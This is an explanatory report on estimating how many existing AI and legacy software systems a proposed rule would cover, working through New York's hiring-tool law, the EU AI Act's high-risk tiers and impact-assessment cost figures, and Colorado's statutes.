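# Estimating which AI systems already in use a proposed rule would cover

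## What has to be counted, and why it is hard

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are adopted after the software they regulate is already in use. Employers, banks and public agencies run large numbers of automated tools, some new and some decades old. A new rule applies to only some of these tools, and those are its coverage. A legislature or agency that estimates coverage before adopting a rule can work out what the rule will cost, how many inspectors it needs, and whether it applies to the systems that prompted it.

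Suppose a city drafts a rule on automated hiring tools, of the kind New York City has adopted. Three tools are already in use there. One employer ranks applicants with a commercial machine-learning product, another uses a spreadsheet that adds up points for degrees and years of experience, and a third has a chatbot that books interviews. All three tools are automated and used in hiring, but whether the rule covers them depends on its wording.

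### Five tests in one scope clause

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The law covers a tool only if it passes five tests, which concern the technology, the use, the actor, the exemptions and the date.

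The technology test is broad. It includes any computational process that produces a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, if the process comes from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or "data analytics". "Data analytics" could describe a formula that a personnel office worked out from its own hiring records twenty years ago. Such a formula would be a legacy tool, meaning older software that its users do not usually call AI.

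The use test is much narrower. The output has to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion in screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the city's final rules count an output as substantial assistance if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a recruiter's judgement. An employer who weighs the score equally with an interview is therefore outside the law, even if a competitor is covered for giving more weight to a score from the same software, so nobody can tell whether the law applies by examining the software alone.

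The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the company that wrote the tool, so a list of vendors would not show who has to comply.

The law's exemptions are ambiguous. It exempts tools that neither support discretionary decisions nor materially affect people, "including, but not limited to," junk email filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases. This could mean that every spreadsheet is exempt, or that a spreadsheet is exempt only if it meets both conditions, in which case the law would still cover the employer's points spreadsheet. Anyone making an estimate has to choose a reading or give a number for each.

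The law took effect on 1 January 2023, with no exception for tools already in use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023.

### The same tests in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act prohibits some practices outright, puts strict duties on high-risk systems, places only transparency duties on others, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, and largely leaves the rest alone. A system can be high-risk by two routes, both set out in the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The product route covers a system that is a product under listed EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The list route covers a system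 whose intended use appears in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including employment.

For hiring tools, the Act's five tests differ from New York's in almost every respect. An AI system, as defined on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which a hand-written points formula might not do. The Act's list of uses is longer than New York's and includes filtering applications, evaluating candidates, dismissing workers, monitoring them, and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. The Act puts duties on providers, who develop and market a system, and on deployers, who use it. Its main exemption, in Article 6(3), covers a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people is never exempt under this provision.

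The two laws differ most in their date tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, systems already on the market by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged CV sorter from 2026 indefinitely, while a town hall with a similar product would have to make it comply. Such clauses may become more common in EU law, as the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) commits the Commission to considering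 "grandfathering" clauses, which exempt what already exists, whenever it proposes legislation.

The table applies both texts to some invented tools, all of them in private use before December 2027.

| Existing tool | New York's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking product whose score outweighs every other criterion | Covered | Listed use, but covered only after a significant design change |
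| The same product, with the score weighted equally with an interview | Not covered | Listed use, but covered only after a significant design change |
| Points spreadsheet | Depends on the reading of the exemption | Depends on whether a fixed formula "infers" |
| Chatbot that books interviews | Not covered: it screens nobody | Probably not covered: a narrow procedural task at most |
| Software that allocates tasks by workers' past behaviour | Not covered: no hiring or promotion | Listed use, but covered only after a significant design change |

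### A number and a share

Estimated coverage is *N* × *s*, where *N* is the number of systems in use and *s* is the share of them that pass all five tests.

The count of systems in use is wrong when the list behind it is incomplete or out of date. Users leave out software they do not think of as AI, or do not know that a supplier has switched on a scoring feature inside a larger package. Retired tools stay on the list. The estimated share that the rule would cover can be wrong because the analyst does not know how much weight recruiters give a score, misreads a clause, or relies on an unrepresentative sample.

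Errors in the number of tools and in the share covered combine. In an invented example, city officials estimate that employers use 1,000 hiring tools and that the proposed rule would cover 30 per cent of them, or 300. If the true number is between 800 and 1,500 and the true share is between 20 and 40 per cent, the rule could cover as few as 160 tools or as many as 600.

The share is the product of smaller shares, one for each test. If 90 per cent of the tools that reach each test pass it, 59 per cent pass all five. If 80 per cent do, the result is 33 per cent. A ten-point underestimate at every test therefore cuts the result by almost half. The analyst also has to measure each share only among the tools that passed the earlier tests. An old points spreadsheet may fail both the technology test and the exemption test, and multiplying two separately measured shares would then count its failure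 twice.

The number of systems and the share that pass the technology test have to describe the same population. A survey that asks employers "Which AI tools do you use?" produces a short list on which nearly everything passes. Purchasing records give a larger number of systems, but they include a lot of ordinary software, so an analyst who multiplies that number by the survey's high share will overstate coverage.

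### Units of count

Anyone counting AI systems first has to decide what unit to count. If 40 agencies each use the same vendor's model for one or more of three purposes, that is one model, 40 deployments and up to 120 use cases, where a use case is one purpose for which an organisation uses a system.

The choice of unit changes the share as well as the total. Suppose all 40 agencies use the model to rank job applicants, draft letters and answer staff questions about leave. A hiring rule would apply only to the ranking, so it would cover the one model and all 40 deployments, but only 40 of the 120 use cases. Both 100 per cent (of models or deployments) and 33 per cent (of use cases) are correct figures for coverage.

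The right unit depends on the purpose of the estimate, and one law can call for several. New York requires an audit of each tool, publication of the results by each employer, and notice to each candidate who lives in the city. Fines accrue for each day of use. Forecasting the demand for auditors requires a count of tools, while the department that handles complaints would want a count of employers.

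In the EU, the unit of counting also determines which systems are existing and which are new. The European Parliament and Council specify that the grace period for existing high-risk systems applies to a "type and model". If a provider lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off date, it may keep selling copies of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A count of installations by date would record a copy installed in 2029 as a new system, even though it may legally be an existing one.

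Published figures often mix units. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, collected 2,451 use cases from 628 companies, about four each, and then reported each company by its riskiest use. A firm with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as a high-risk firm. This is a sensible way to show how many companies face the heavier duties, but the share of high-risk companies will normally be larger than the share of high-risk use cases. The institute nevertheless compares its result with the European Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI *applications* would be high-risk.

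### When the text reaches the wrong systems

A rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. Over-inclusion means the rule covers systems its purpose does not call for, as when San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city departments turned out to cover staff iPhones. Under-inclusion means the rule misses systems it should cover to serve its purpose.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act contains an example of each. The European Parliament and Council found that the Act's original definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked extending high-risk status further than the Act's approach justified. They narrowed the definition so that a component that serves only convenience or performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also extended the Act's prohibitions to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real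 people without their consent. The original list of prohibitions did not explicitly mention "nudification" apps, which had since spread widely. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Misclassification occurs when whoever applies a rule puts a system in the wrong legal category, even if the text is well drafted. For example, an employer might decide that a hiring law doesn't cover a ranking product when it does. Over-inclusion occurs when the law itself covers something it shouldn't, such as a harmless spreadsheet. An over-included system belongs in an estimate of coverage because the rule does apply to it, whereas a misclassified system is an error in the estimate. A legislature has to amend the text to fix over-inclusion, but a regulator can address misclassification by issuing guidance or checking people's work.

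The AI Act leaves room for misclassification because the provider makes the first judgement. A provider that thinks Article 6(3) exempts its system documents its reasons and registers the system. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of measuring risk that gives a lower category. Providers are also likely to make honest mistakes. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines with worked examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not come out until 19 May. Researchers who classify systems from outside have the same difficulty, and appliedAI Institute for Europe concedes that its reviewers may have put some use cases in the wrong class.

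### Who has to make an estimate

In the United States the duty comes from the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. When a federal agency has to publish a proposed rule for comment, it must normally analyse the rule's effect on small entities (small businesses, small organisations and small local governments). The United States Code's *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis* (2024), 5 U.S.C. 603, requires this analysis to include an estimate, "where feasible", of how many small entities the rule would cover. For the final rule, the agency must give an estimate or explain why it has none, according to the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site.

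This duty requires agencies to count small organisations, but not to list or count products or systems. The count would leave out a large bank with fifty scoring systems and include a small lender with five only once. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a report by Congress's audit office, notes that an agency can skip the analysis if its head certifies that the rule would not have a significant economic effect on a "substantial number of small entities". The duty applies only to federal agencies, so Congress can pass an AI statute, and a city council can pass an ordinance, without any such estimate.

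The EU's procedure is broader and looser. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) requires every impact assessment to explain what impacts the policy options would have, who would be affected, and how the options compare. Officials should quantify significant impacts if they can, with effort proportionate to the stakes. An assessment can answer these questions with a count of companies and a cost for each, without listing the systems a proposal would cover.

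In April 2026 the European Commission announced that it would carry out more impact assessments but limit them to a proposal's key impacts, starting immediately, before its revised guidelines are ready. It may still depart from some of its standards in cases of extreme urgency. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that the reform weakens procedural safeguards and creates a separate category of "targeted initiatives" for measures that optimise existing legislation. An amendment to an AI rule's scope could plausibly fall into that category, even though it would change which existing systems the rule covers.

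## Estimates in official impact assessments

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff document that accompanied the proposed AI Act in April 2021, estimated that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. Commission officials had no count of systems in use. They needed a share to calculate costs, so they inferred one from how narrow they intended the high-risk category to be. Researchers have since tested the range on samples of real systems.

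### Where the 5 to 15 per cent comes from

The assessment compared several ways of regulating AI. Option 3, the basis for the proposal, would impose mandatory requirements only on high-risk applications, while option 4 would impose them on all applications. To estimate the cost of option 3, officials needed to know what fraction of applications it covered. On page 68 they acknowledged that they could not estimate the cost precisely, because "the legislator has not yet decided the list of high-risk applications". They nonetheless reasoned that the requirements should affect no more than 5 to 15 per cent of applications, because high-risk status depended on "exceptional circumstances".

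The drafters' intentions don't reliably indicate the size of the category, because a use can be both serious and common. Sorting job applications is on the list because a bad decision can damage someone's prospects, but companies also commonly buy software for it. The phrase "no more than 5% to 15%" is also odd, since it gives two values for a maximum. If the maximum is 15 per cent, the 5 per cent figure does not establish a minimum, yet officials used it to calculate the bottom of their cost range.

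On page 69, officials estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of applications are high-risk, without the earlier caveat or any new evidence. Only some high-risk applications would need a check by an outside body, so officials took 5 per cent as "a reasonable estimate" for those.

### How officials chose the list

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two verdicts from the Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments. In December 2020 the Board rejected the first draft, which said less than the later one about which uses would be high-risk. Among other things, the Board asked for "a clear definition and substantiation of the definition and list of high-risk systems" and for an explanation of how anyone could reliably identify high risks. It did not ask how many systems the list would cover.

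Officials responded with a new annex on how they had chosen the stand-alone uses, meaning those outside product-safety law. They started from a large pool of examples:

- 132 use cases from a report by ISO, the international standards body
- uses that the European Parliament had called high-risk in a 2020 resolution
- findings from the supporting study, court cases and academic literature
- a pilot of the EU's AI ethics guidelines with more than 350 stakeholders, including 50 in-depth case studies
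- responses to a public consultation.

They assessed this pool against ten criteria, such as how widely organisations already use a system, how many people it could harm, whether those people can opt out, and whether the outcome is reversible. They discarded uses that did no relevant harm, or whose harm was not likely or severe enough. The remaining uses included recruitment, credit scoring, student assessment, emergency dispatch and decisions on social benefits.

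Using a catalogue of examples is a sensible way to decide what a rule ought to cover, but it cannot show how many systems already in use would fall under the rule. A catalogue has one entry for each example, however many organisations do the same thing. One of the ISO cases is a lending system called "Loan in 7 minutes", and another matches children to daycare centres. Each is one entry out of 132, although lenders that score applicants by computer presumably far outnumber authorities that allocate daycare places with AI. Old scoring formulas are also less likely than new products to appear in a catalogue of AI examples.

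The annex cites at least eleven of the 132 cases in the ISO catalogue as evidence for its high-risk uses. That is about 8 per cent, a figure the Commission did not calculate. It falls within the estimated range of 5 to 15 per cent but does not support that estimate, because it depends on which examples ISO collected. Ten more examples of credit scoring would have raised the percentage even if no more banks were using AI.

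The screening also left out systems that are high-risk by the product route. For those, another annex lists 19 EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and aircraft. The list doesn't show how many of these products contain AI, yet the 5 to 15 per cent is supposed to be a share of all applications, including the ones in such products.

### From a share to a cost

The European Commission's cost calculation assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, a figure for which it cites three company web pages. It estimates that the supplier would spend €2,763 per system to meet the requirements on data, €4,390 for those on documentation and €3,627 for those on information for users. Officials rounded the total of €10,780 to €10,000, then subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000.

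Officials put the €6,000 to €7,000 cost of meeting the requirements at roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the €170,000 development cost, although it is only 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. They applied the 4 to 5 per cent to €65 billion, the top of the €30–65 billion forecast range for EU investment in AI in 2025, and got a cost of about €3 billion if the requirements applied to all AI. Taking 5 to 15 per cent of that gives €150–450 million, which appears in the published text as "€100 million to €500 million".

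The amounts below are recalculated from the same inputs, with compliance costs at 4 to 5 per cent of investment. Only the shares of 5 and 15 per cent come from the Commission's cost range.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Cost in 2025 with €30 billion invested | Cost in 2025 with €65 billion invested |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €60–75 million | €130–163 million |
| 10% | €120–150 million | €260–325 million |
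| 15% | €180–225 million | €390–488 million |
| 25% | €300–375 million | €650–813 million |
| 100% | €1.2–1.5 billion | €2.6–3.25 billion |

If a quarter of AI is high-risk, the cost is well above the Commission's maximum at the upper forecast but within the published range at the lower one. The cost estimate could therefore be right even if the estimated share of high-risk AI was badly wrong, so adding up what companies eventually spend could not confirm that the share is 5 to 15 per cent.

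The high-risk share also had a large effect on how the options compared. Regulating all AI would cost about €3 billion, six to thirty times as much as regulating only high-risk systems. If 25 per cent of systems were high-risk, it would cost four times as much. Officials used the same requirements and cost per system for both options, so the whole difference in compliance costs came from the high-risk share, which they had not measured.

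The Board approved the second draft in March 2021, but complained that it "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels and does not present their sources". Officials then expanded the annex on methods. The Board did not mention the estimate of 5 to 15 per cent in either of its opinions.

### Shares of applications, money and companies

The Commission estimated a share of applications and multiplied it by an amount of money. This works only if high-risk applications cost as much on average as the others. Suppose a country has 100 AI applications, of which ten are high-risk and cost €800,000 each, while the other 90 cost €100,000 each. The average is €170,000, as in the assessment, but the high-risk systems make up 10 per cent of the applications and 47 per cent of the investment.

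Whether this matters depends on whether compliance costs rise with the cost of building a system. If compliance costs €6,800 for every high-risk system, the total for the ten is €68,000, and the Commission's method gives the right answer. If it costs 4 per cent of each system's development cost, the total is €320,000, almost five times as much. The assessment describes most of these costs as fixed for each new application, which supports the lower figure. But a large medical system probably needs more documentation than a small CV filter, and if so, an analyst also needs to know the high-risk share of spending.

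The Commission's figure of €65 billion for AI investment in 2025 does not show how many AI systems are already in use. It covers one year's spending, mostly on new projects. A benefits-scoring tool that an agency built in 2012 and has barely changed since would add almost nothing to it, even if thousands of decisions a year depend on the tool. The Commission was estimating the cost of a rule for future products, so investment was a reasonable measure for its purpose.

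The share of AI applications that are high-risk cannot be used as an estimate of the share of companies affected. The assessment states that the "vast majority" of small and medium-sized enterprises would be unaffected, which is plausible if it counts firms that develop no AI, such as bakeries and builders. It assumes that firms that do develop AI produce one or at most two applications a year, or five to ten over five years. If each application had a 15 per cent chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, between 56 and 80 per cent of these firms would have at least one high-risk application after five years. With a 5 per cent chance, the range would be 23 to 40 per cent. Real firms specialise, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above the share of applications.

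The number of applications also determines how many inspectors a country needs. According to the assessment, the cost to national authorities depends partly on how many applications they monitor. The assessment allows for between 1 and 25 full-time staff in each member state, a range too wide for a government to have used to plan a budget.

### The supporting study and its "AI units"

The cost figures came from a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to estimate how much AI there was as well as what compliance would cost. They took a high and a low commercial forecast of the world AI market and assumed that 22 per cent of it was in the EU, based on Europe's share of the AI software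 market. This gave EU investment of €31.7 billion to €66.3 billion in 2025, which they divided by €170,000 to get a number of "AI units".

The division gives about 186,000 to 390,000 units. The study assumes that 10 per cent of AI is high-risk, which would be 19,000 to 39,000 units. Each unit represents €170,000 of spending rather than one AI system, so these numbers are not the *N* and *s* of a coverage estimate. A €17 million hospital system counts as a hundred units, while ten chatbots at €17,000 each count as one. If analysts halved their guess at the average price, the number of units would double without any change in the software in use.

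Renda and colleagues qualify the 10 per cent figure, writing that the "actual proportion is unknown" and depends on how the law defines high-risk systems. They add that companies would respond to the law, which would change the amount invested in high-risk AI. A provider might drop a product or redesign it to stay out of the category. An estimate made before the law is adopted can therefore be wrong about the systems in use a few years later, even if it is right about existing ones.

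Assuming 10 per cent coverage, the study puts compliance costs at €347–726 million in 2025, compared with the Commission's €100–500 million. Coverage explains little of the gap, since 10 per cent is the middle of the Commission's range. The study's total includes the cost of making systems robust and accurate (€10,733 per unit) and of human oversight (€7,764). The Commission left out robustness and accuracy because any supplier has to make a product that works, and reported human oversight separately because users bear most of that cost.

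The study drew on an Ipsos survey, with 8,661 interviews across the EU, that asked firms whether they used AI. But Renda and colleagues used the answers only to divide the total cost among 17 economic sectors. Knowing that a firm uses AI and which sector it belongs to is not enough to tell how many AI systems it has or whether any of them is high-risk.

Even a full list of systems would not have settled how to count them. Companies often buy an AI system and retrain it on their own data before putting it into a product. The study's team could not tell how an outside assessor would handle such a case. The software would count as two regulated systems if the supplier and the buyer each needed a certificate, or as one if a single assessment covered both sets of training data.

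### The dispute over €31 billion

Mueller (2021) put the cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. The Center for Data Innovation published the report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, in July 2021. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry US think tank. In its summary, ITIF (2021) says that the estimate draws on the Commission's impact assessment and further analyses, and that it leaves out harms that nobody can quantify, such as lost investment in start-ups and entrepreneurs moving abroad. This suggests that the Center thought €31 billion was too low.

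CEPS, which had worked on the supporting study, replied to Mueller in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. According to the paper, Mueller had probably multiplied all forecast AI investment for 2021 to 2025 by 17 per cent, the study's cost estimate for a company that met none of the requirements beforehand. CEPS objected that most AI would not be high-risk and that companies already do part of what the Act requires.

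The study's yearly figures support this explanation. The sums in the table are recalculated from those figures for 2021 to 2025, using the higher market forecast.

| Share of AI covered | Work companies do anyway | Total for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Counted as a cost | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Deducted | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | Counted as a cost | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Deducted | €2.4 billion |

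The top row matches Mueller's total. Deducting existing work lowers that total by less than a quarter, but reducing the coverage from all AI to 10 per cent divides it by ten. Coverage therefore accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. The lower market forecast reduces the bottom row to about €1 billion.

CEPS is right about the €31 billion. The proposal put its main requirements only on high-risk systems, but that total applies the cost of those requirements to every AI system, which is closer to the Commission's option 4. Mueller's paper did estimate that high-risk sectors, including education, finance and health, made up 35 per cent of the economy. CEPS answers that the Act regulates particular applications within these sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that decides admissions or assesses students, but not timetabling programs. Even if 35 per cent were the right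 share of AI, the study's model would give about €11 billion, before deducting the cost of work that companies do anyway.

The two sides also disagreed about the cost to a single company. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS traced this to its own estimates for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for developing and checking products. Setting one up from nothing could cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. A firm that already has such a system would pay much less.

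Mueller defended counting the cost of quality management, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*. Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place. Mueller's objection has some merit for small firms, since officials offered little evidence that a start-up selling its first hiring tool would already have such a system. But it doesn't support the €31 billion figure, because the study's figures produce that total without any quality management costs.

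Mueller also told the reporter that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". His critics agreed, but neither side had measured that fraction. CEPS defended its 10 per cent as consistent with the Commission's 5 to 15 per cent, which was itself inferred from the word "exceptional". Because both figures were guesses and one team worked for the other, their agreement is not independent evidence for either. CEPS acknowledged that other researchers could reasonably challenge its assumption. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on the Center's, but it looked at costs to individual organisations and left the economy-wide total for later.

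### A share of what?

A few months later, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in the Center's *More Than Meets The AI* that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide array of ordinary software. If they were right, the market forecasts behind both cost estimates left out software that the draft would cover, because companies do not usually report revenue from ordinary software as AI revenue.

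The European Commission had itself noted, in a footnote to the assessment, that most AI systems at the time were rule-based, meaning that they followed rules written by programmers instead of learning from data. Whether such systems count as AI affects both the number of high-risk systems and their share of the total, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country has 1,000 systems that learn from data, of which 150, or 15 per cent, are high-risk. If a broader definition adds 2,000 rule-based systems, 60 of which have a high-risk use, the share drops to 7 per cent, which makes the law look narrower, even though the number of high-risk systems rises from 150 to 210.

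## Testing definitions and cut-off dates on older software

Whether a law covers rule-based software depends on its wording. An analyst can test the wording by applying it to some familiar tools. This takes very little time or money, and drafters can do it before they publish a bill. The test shows which kinds of software a definition covers, but the analyst still needs a count of each kind to estimate how many systems the rule would cover.

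The four tools below are all common, and some offices have run similar ones for decades.

- A spreadsheet ranks job applicants by adding up points for degrees and years of experience. A personnel officer chose the points.
- A bank's credit score uses logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome (here, default) from past cases. Analysts fitted it to old loans and then fixed the weights.
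- A benefits office's rule engine checks claims against conditions, such as an income limit, that programmers copied from the law.
- A spam filter learned to recognise junk from emails that people had labelled.

### The EU definition from 2021 to 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, if its developers used at least one technique from an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems and deductive engines), and statistical approaches. The spam filter and the credit score easily qualify. The rule engine probably does too, if a program that applies legal conditions to a claim is a deductive engine. The spreadsheet is doubtful because adding up points is arithmetic, but it would have qualified if the officer had derived the points statistically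 from the records of past recruits. Barczentewicz and Mueller were describing tools like these when they complained that the draft would regulate ordinary software.

The final Act dropped the annex and instead requires that a system "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but no longer mentions statistics. It also excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". That removes the spreadsheet and probably the rule engine, but the spam filter is still covered. The credit score probably is too, because its weights came from data, although a bank could point out that legislators deleted the statistical category.

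*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets this text. The European Commission approved the content on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July. The guidelines split the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Every computer program is "machine-based". Adaptiveness, meaning the ability to learn while in use, is optional. A program has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself from data that someone typed in, so even the points spreadsheet meets that element. Whether the definition covers a system therefore depends mainly on whether the system infers.

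The guidelines are fairly clear about two of the tools. Standard spreadsheet software without AI functions is "basic data processing" and falls outside the definition, while a spam filter trained on labelled emails is one of the Commission's examples of an AI system.

The spreadsheet's history can still change the result. Software counts as basic data processing only if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, including development. Suppose a consultant worked out the points in 2004 by running a regression on personnel records, then rounded them and typed them in. That spreadsheet involved modelling, while an identical one with points chosen by hand did not. If the consultant is long gone and left no notes, nobody can now tell which kind the employer has.

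### Is logistic regression AI?

The guidelines are least clear about the credit score. This matters because lenders have long used regression to assess people's creditworthiness, and AI that does this may be high-risk under the Act, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* points out.

The European Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The law firm Orrick words the exclusion similarly in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The wording could mean that only software for speeding up such methods is outside the definition. The Commission's examples fit that reading. One is a machine-learning model that speeds up a weather simulation, and another allocates bandwidth on a satellite. A credit score doesn't speed up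 anything, so on this reading the exclusion would not apply to it.

The passage could also mean that regression models are excluded. The next sentence says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use can be a sign of this. Regression has been used for a very long time. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) calls the guidelines "explicit" about this exclusion, but lawyers could quote the same sentence to argue for or against it.

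Other passages support arguments on both sides. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples paired with the correct answer, which is how the bank fitted its score to loans that customers had or had not repaid. It also lists fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as AI, and some of those could use logistic regression. But it excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could achieve. Its examples of such rules are averages, such as using last week's mean temperature to forecast tomorrow's. If only averages count as basic rules, the exclusion would not cover any credit score worth using. If regression also counts, the exclusion would extend to a neural network that predicts defaults no better than a regression does.

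In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls performance a strange ground for deciding what is AI. Performance is also an impractical test for estimating coverage, because product documents show which method a supplier used but not whether a simpler one would do as well. To find that out, an analyst needs the data and has to run both methods.

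The general principles in the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification do not resolve this. The Commission states there that a system must first meet the definition of AI and that not every automated decision-making system does, and it refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for details. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, an estimate for lending should give one figure that includes systems based on regression and another that excludes them.

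### Two rule engines with the same rules

The result for the benefits office depends on how its software works internally, even when two offices reach the same decision on every claim. In one office, programmers wrote the conditions into the code in a fixed order. In the other, staff keep the same conditions in a separate store of rules, and an inference engine works out which ones apply and chains them together.

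The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that operate on "fixed human-programmed rules", which describes the first office's software. They include expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, and give early medical diagnosis programs as an example. The second office's software seems closer to an expert system. However, the boundary is unclear. The guidelines list sorting and matching among the operations expert systems use to reason, yet treat a database that sorts or filters customers as basic data processing. A later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

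| Tool | 2021 draft | Final text | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet with points chosen by hand | Doubtful | Out | Out |
| Logistic-regression credit score | In | Probably in | Unclear |
| Benefits rule engine | Probably in | Probably out | Out if rules run in a fixed order, probably in if an inference engine chains them |
| Spam filter | In | In | In |

An invented example shows how this uncertainty can affect an estimate. Suppose a country has 1,000 old tools with uses on the high-risk list: 200 spreadsheets with hand-chosen points, 300 regression scores, 300 rule engines with a fixed order, 100 with an inference engine, and 100 newer machine-learning models. The 2021 draft would cover 800 if all the rule engines count and the spreadsheets do not. Under the 2025 guidelines, the figure is 100 if regression and inference engines are both excluded, and 500 if both are included.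 This fivefold range comes from the technology test alone, before the analyst has considered exemptions or dates.

The spam filter counts as an AI system under every version of the definition, but this has little effect because filtering junk mail is not a high-risk use. The Commission expects the Act to place no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems.

### Colorado's list of exclusions

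Colorado has tried two technology tests. Its 2024 AI act, like the EU's, covered only systems that infer how to generate outputs. It also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about, for example, a job or a loan. An employer whose spreadsheet determined whom to interview therefore could not have relied on this exclusion, but could still have argued that the spreadsheet did not infer anything.

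That act never took effect. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026) attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry that the act was too prescriptive. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, conceded that the earlier law was "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027, although a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Colorado businesses therefore have no duties under either version in December 2026.

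The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has a broader technology test. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, describes the replacement as "far narrower", which is fair as a description of its duties. The law covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output that people use in decisions about an individual, even if the software doesn't infer anything. The use test narrows this coverage by requiring the output to "materially influence" a consequential decision, which means that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

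The four tools come out differently than in Europe:

- **The credit score is covered.** It computes a score from personal data and affects lending, and it makes no difference whether regression is AI. The extra work may be small, because a lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law can meet the state's notice duties with them.
- **The rule engine passes the technology test**, and eligibility for public benefits is a listed use. But the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which would include a private contractor and may not include a county benefits office.
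- **The spam filter is excluded by name.**
- **The spreadsheet is unclear.** The law excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning. A recruiter who reads every row before deciding is presumably analysing it, whereas one who phones the top ten names arguably isn't.

The spreadsheet with points from a regression raises the same problem in Colorado as in the EU. Colorado's law excludes it only if regression is not machine learning, and the law's list of definitions does not include "machine learning".

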